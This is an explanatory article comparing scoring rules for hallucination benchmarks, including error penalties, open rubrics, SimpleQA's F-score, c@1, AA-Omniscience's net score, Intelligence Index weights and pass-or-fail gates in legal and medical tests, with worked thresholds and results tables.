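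Separate hallucination tests may not change the incentive to guess if developers pay more attention to accuracy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its grading scale could still put "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also concludes that adding a few hallucination tests is not enough while the main leaderboards reward lucky guesses.

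Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten, also publishes a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. This doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model that answered every question falsely with a stated confidence of 0% would have a calibration error of zero.

### Telling the model what an error costs

A simple remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − L(1 − p) if it answers. Answering pays when this is above zero:

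p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is 0 and the score is ordinary accuracy. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Teachers have long marked multiple-choice exams with such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, because a model can't adjust to a rule it hasn't been given. They call this an open rubric.

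They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered both normally and with a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which it wrote two independent answers and then judged whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it declined. The researchers used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for errors, and described them to the models as the equivalent credit for abstaining. For example, a penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit for an abstention and none for an error.

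The table gives the average score per question for penalties of 0 and 1. In each cell, the first number is the model's ordinary score and the second is its score with the safeguard.

| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
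| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy when the questions didn't state the rule. A developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it, even though it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14% (the first column minus the second). When the questions stated the rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty.

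At a penalty of 0, declining to answer can't improve the score, so the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of two answers. The improvement at that penalty therefore comes from a second attempt, not from better judgement about when to decline.

Stating the rule also raised scores without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5, which had declined about a third of the questions, gained 9 points of accuracy when told to guess, so its original accuracy had understated how many questions it could answer correctly.

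The models didn't adjust enough when the penalty for errors was higher. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models answered many questions that they should have been too unsure to try.

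Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an open rubric is less realistic than an ordinary question, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Someone who asks how hot leftovers should be doesn't add that a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good. A high score under stated penalties shows that a model can adjust its caution, but not that its level of caution will be sensible when no penalty is stated.

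### The net score

AA-Omniscience's net score is the formula above with a penalty of 1, so guessing raises the expected score when confidence is above 0.5. Jackson and colleagues say they built the score on a suggestion by Wei and colleagues in SimpleQA, which left the size of the penalty open. They chose 1 so that an error would subtract as much as a correct answer adds.

The main advantage of this score is that it uses the same threshold for every model. Its main weakness is that very different models can tie. A model that declines every question scores 0, and so does one that gets half the questions right and half wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of the 36 they tested at launch.

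A threshold of 0.5 also suits some uses better than others, since a 60% chance of being right may be enough for a pub quiz but not for advice on reheating chicken. Because the test's instructions don't state the penalty, a cautious model may lose points by assuming a higher penalty than the test applies.

### SimpleQA's F-score

SimpleQA combines its results differently. As Bang and colleagues explain, its F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions attempted. If a model gets c questions right, gets i wrong and declines a, the formula simplifies to:

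F = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + a)

If the model answers a question it would have declined, the denominator rises by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The numerator rises by 2 if the answer is right, so by 2p on average. The score improves if 2p ÷ 1 is greater than the existing ratio, F. Guessing therefore pays when:

p > F ÷ 2

The threshold can't exceed 0.5, and it falls as the model gets worse, so the models that know the least have the strongest incentive to guess. A model with an F-score of 0.8 should answer when it is at least 40% sure, and one with an F-score of 0.1 should answer when it is at least 5% sure.

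The choice of score can change whether a training method appears to help. In Amatya and colleagues' test on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the FactGRPO method gave 18 more right answers than the original model and 380 more wrong ones. The F-score rose from 0.057 to 0.066, while the net score fell from −0.12 to −0.48. The F-score rose because the 18 additional right answers were 4.5% of the 398 additional answers, above the original model's guessing threshold of just under 3%.

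The F-score is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for national use, applies it to a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions so that abstention is "neither free nor fatal". *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) uses an F-score to judge a method that attaches a small set of trained numbers to each question and leaves the model unchanged, and reports generally higher scores than with ordinary prompting. An F-score can rise through more right answers, fewer wrong ones or more guessing, so readers also need the separate rates to know whether hallucination has fallen.

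### Harmonic means and their critics

The F-score comes from research on search engines, where precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves. In *Information Retrieval* (1979), van Rijsbergen derived the underlying measure from assumptions about how users trade precision against recall. His general version has a parameter, β, which is the ratio of recall to precision at which a user would give up a small amount of one for an equal gain in the other. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary harmonic mean. Small, equal gains in precision and recall then raise the score equally if the two are equal, and otherwise a gain in the lower one raises it more.

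The harmonic mean of precision and recall is a reasonable way to judge a search engine. It gives a system that returns every document a score close to zero, while a simple average would give it about half marks.

The reasoning does not apply well to short answers. Accuracy can never be higher than the share of attempts that are correct, because it divides the same number of right answers by at least as many questions. A gain in accuracy therefore always raises the harmonic mean at least as much as an equal gain in the other share. For GPT-5-mini, with an accuracy of 16.0% and 43.5% of attempts correct, a small gain in accuracy raises it about seven times as much. Errors can also do more harm in short answers than in search, since a wrong temperature can make someone ill, while an irrelevant search result wastes a few seconds.

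Hand and Christen raised a more general objection in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms* (2018). They showed that the F-measure is also an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall, but with weights that depend on how many items a system selects. Precision and recall are therefore weighted differently for two systems that select different numbers of items. In SimpleQA's version, the weight on accuracy is the number of questions divided by the sum of questions and attempts. This weight is 73% for GPT-5-mini and 51% for o4-mini, so their F-scores of 0.23 and 0.21 are averages with different weights.

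Powers, in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015), objected that the measure ignores true negatives, the items that a system correctly rejects. The closest equivalent here is a question that a model rightly declines because it would have answered incorrectly. Declining adds nothing to the numerator of the formula and adds less to the denominator than a wrong answer would.

A measure called c@1 does give direct credit for declining. Peñas and Rodrigo proposed it in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (2011) for tests of question-answering systems. With n questions in total, it is:

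c@1 = (c + a × c ÷ n) ÷ n

Each declined question earns credit equal to the system's overall accuracy, as if the system would have answered those questions as accurately as it did the whole test. A system that declines every question therefore scores 0.

However, a weak model gets little credit for declining. On a long test, guessing raises the expected score when p is above roughly c ÷ (n + a), which is always below the model's accuracy if it declines anything. A model that is right 5% of the time should therefore guess on almost everything. In the FactGRPO example, c@1 rises from 0.062 to 0.074 despite the 380 extra errors, as the F-score does.

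### Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index combines nine tests into a single ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience supplies 15% of version 5.0.1. The index doesn't use the net score. It gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate, so a model can earn up to 15 points out of 100:

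points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

The guessing threshold for this combination is harder to see because the hallucination rate divides wrong answers only by the questions the model didn't get fully right. Artificial Analysis doesn't report this threshold, so the derivation below uses the published weights.

Let n be the number of questions, u the share the model does not answer correctly, and h its hallucination rate. Suppose the model answers one question it would otherwise have declined.

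- If the answer is right, accuracy rises by 1/n, which earns 10/n points. But the hallucination rate now has a smaller denominator, so it rises by about h/(un) and costs 5h/(un) points.
- If the answer is wrong, the hallucination rate rises by 1/(un), which costs 5/(un) points.

The model gains on average if p × (10 − 5h/u) is greater than (1 − p) × 5/u. Multiplying both sides by u/5 gives p(2u − h) > 1 − p, so guessing pays when:

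p > 1 ÷ (1 + 2u − h)

This approximation is very close for a test with 3,000 questions. Here are the thresholds under each rule for two invented models that both have a hallucination rate of 0.3. For every 100 questions, the stronger model gets 60 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 28. The weaker model gets 20 right, gets 24 wrong and declines 56.

| Scoring rule | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
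| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| c@1 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Net score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Intelligence Index weights | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Error penalty of 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Compared with the net score, the index weights discourage guessing more for the stronger model and less for the weaker one. At 55% confidence, for example, the stronger model would do better on the net score by answering but better on the index by declining.

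The formula can also lower a model's score for giving an answer that is certain to be correct. This happens when u is less than half of h, which puts the threshold above 1. Claude Fable 5.1 (max) may be an example. It failed to answer about 32% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of about 69%, which gives a threshold of 1.05. Because these figures are rounded, the true threshold could be slightly below 1, but replacing one of the model's abstentions with a correct answer would barely raise its score and might lower it.

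In an extreme case, one model gets 99 of 100 questions right and one wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered the one question it didn't get right instead of declining it, and it earns 9.9 points. Another model gets 50 right and declines the other 50. Its hallucination rate is zero and it earns 10 points, although few users would choose it over the first model.

A model that declined every question would earn 5 points, the same as one that answered every question and got half right. The denominator causes these problems, not the decision to penalise errors. If the index kept the same weights but used 1 minus the share of all questions answered wrong, the guessing threshold would be one third for every model.

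The hallucination component is also a small part of the index. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has twice the weight and gives credit only for correct answers, so guessing can raise a model's score there however low its confidence. Kalai and colleagues describe this imbalance. The index still brings at least some penalty for guessing into a headline ranking.

### Scores that drop to zero after one error

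Some tests of longer work use a gate instead of a penalty, so one serious error reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Harvey LAB-AA is a test of legal work based on 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. In version 1.1, agents read case documents and write memos, summaries and similar files. Three judge models mark each piece of work against 44 to 90 criteria (median 55).

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* scores each task by the share of judges who find that the work meets every criterion, then averages over tasks to get the headline score. A task scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an error that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Minor errors appear in the published results but don't affect the score. The benchmark penalizes hallucinations this way because Harvey's studies had found that they were a primary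 factor in which work legal professionals preferred.

One judge lists possible false statements with evidence, and a second re-examines each and can dismiss it or change its severity. The judges look for statements that contradict the case documents, wrongly attribute content to them, or make specific claims about the case that the documents don't support. The judges don't check citations of statutes and court decisions, so a precedent that an agent invented wouldn't trigger the gate.

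These results for four models show the effect of the scoring:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 (max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |

Muse Spark met more criteria than any other model in the top 15, but its headline score was less than half of Astra for Law's. This makes sense if a lawyer who finds one invented fact in a memo would have to recheck every page.

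Both the gate and missed criteria lower the scores. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so the gate can have affected at most about 3% of its tasks. It lost most of the other points because it missed at least one criterion in a task. GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark have nearly the same headline score, but GPT-6 Astra rarely hallucinated and missed more criteria than Muse Spark. A law firm choosing between them would also need the other two columns.

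In MLCR-AA, a test on long medical records, a response passes only if a majority of three judges find it both complete and free of claims that contradict the record, according to Artificial Analysis. The judges also consider claims about matters outside the reference answer, so the test catches errors that a contradiction rate based on reference facts would miss. But a response can pass with an invented detail that the record neither supports nor rules out. Harvey LAB-AA's check would flag such a detail if it was specific to the case.

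Like Vectara's pass-or-fail rating of summaries, a gate favours short answers, and it penalises long ones severely. If each statement had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of answers with 100 statements would contain no errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). For 90% of them to pass, the error rate per statement would have to be about 0.1%. Real errors tend to cluster, so more answers would pass at the same error rate.

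The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged one true statement in 1,000 would fail about 10% of error-free answers with 100 statements. Restricting the gate to material errors and having another judge review each flag should reduce these wrongful failures, though the review may also dismiss some real errors.

The clear advantage of a gate over a rate per statement is that padding doesn't help. The leftovers answer with three false statements would fail no matter how many trivial true statements the model added. But once an answer contains a serious error, a gate gives no incentive to avoid more errors, because the score can't fall any further.

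A gate also doesn't necessarily reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. In Harvey LAB-AA, abandoning a task scores zero, just like submitting work with a material hallucination. If a criterion requires a fact that the model can't confirm, leaving it out already prevents a full pass, so the model may as well guess. The model is better off omitting unconfirmed details that no criterion requires. MLCR-AA partly avoids this problem by requiring a response to point out gaps in the medical record when they matter to the conclusion.

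Gates can also apply to omissions. In ITBench-AA, where agents try to find the causes of failures in computer systems, a diagnosis scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct. This scoring suits a task where an engineer can quickly rule out a false lead but might never find a missing cause.

### Weighting errors by severity

A gate based on material errors is an extreme form of severity weighting, because one serious error outweighs everything else and minor errors have no effect. A more gradual method gives each class of error its own penalty. For the leftovers answer, an evaluator might subtract 9 points for an unsafe temperature and 1 point for a wrong claim about how long frozen soup keeps its taste. By the earlier formula, a model should be more than 90% sure before giving a temperature and more than 50% sure before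 commenting on taste.

Weighting errors by severity matches how careful people behave, but someone has to choose the weights. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false claim about how much an elevator can carry. They also acknowledge that different harms are hard to compare, which is one reason they prefer to state a penalty in the question instead of having a judge assess severity afterwards.

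In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, the choice of weights can determine which version scores higher. Of their two best versions, one had one fewer major hallucination but ten more major omissions than the other. It is better only if a major hallucination does more than ten times as much harm as a major omission, and doctors who agree on the counts could still disagree about that ratio.

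### One number or several

The argument for a combined score is mainly about incentives. Developers have to choose between versions of a model, and many readers look only at a leaderboard's headline score. If that score measures only accuracy, a safeguard that removes two thirds of the errors can make a model look worse, as it did for GPT-5. A separate hallucination rate further down the page may not change which version developers choose.

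The argument against single scores is that each one sets how much a wrong answer counts relative to a right one, often implicitly, and the ranking of models can depend on that weight. The results in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* for the original AA-Omniscience imply that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered about 40% of all questions wrong and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%. The table applies several scoring rules to the two models' results, treating partly correct answers as abstentions.

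| Scoring rule | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 43% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Net score | 13 | 10 |
| Intelligence Index weights, out of 15 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Error penalty of 3 | −67 | −56 |

Gemini is ahead under the first three rules and Claude under the last two. With a fixed penalty, the order changes when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 1.5 times the credit for a right one. A student who checks every answer might reasonably choose Gemini, while someone building an unsupervised helpline might choose Claude or neither, since both have negative scores at a penalty of 3.

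Publishing the numbers of right, wrong, partly correct and declined answers lets readers apply their own penalty for errors. They can't recover these numbers from a combined score alone. On a 100-question test, a net score of 10 (right answers minus wrong answers) could mean that a model got 10 questions right and declined the other 90, or that it got 55 right and 45 wrong.
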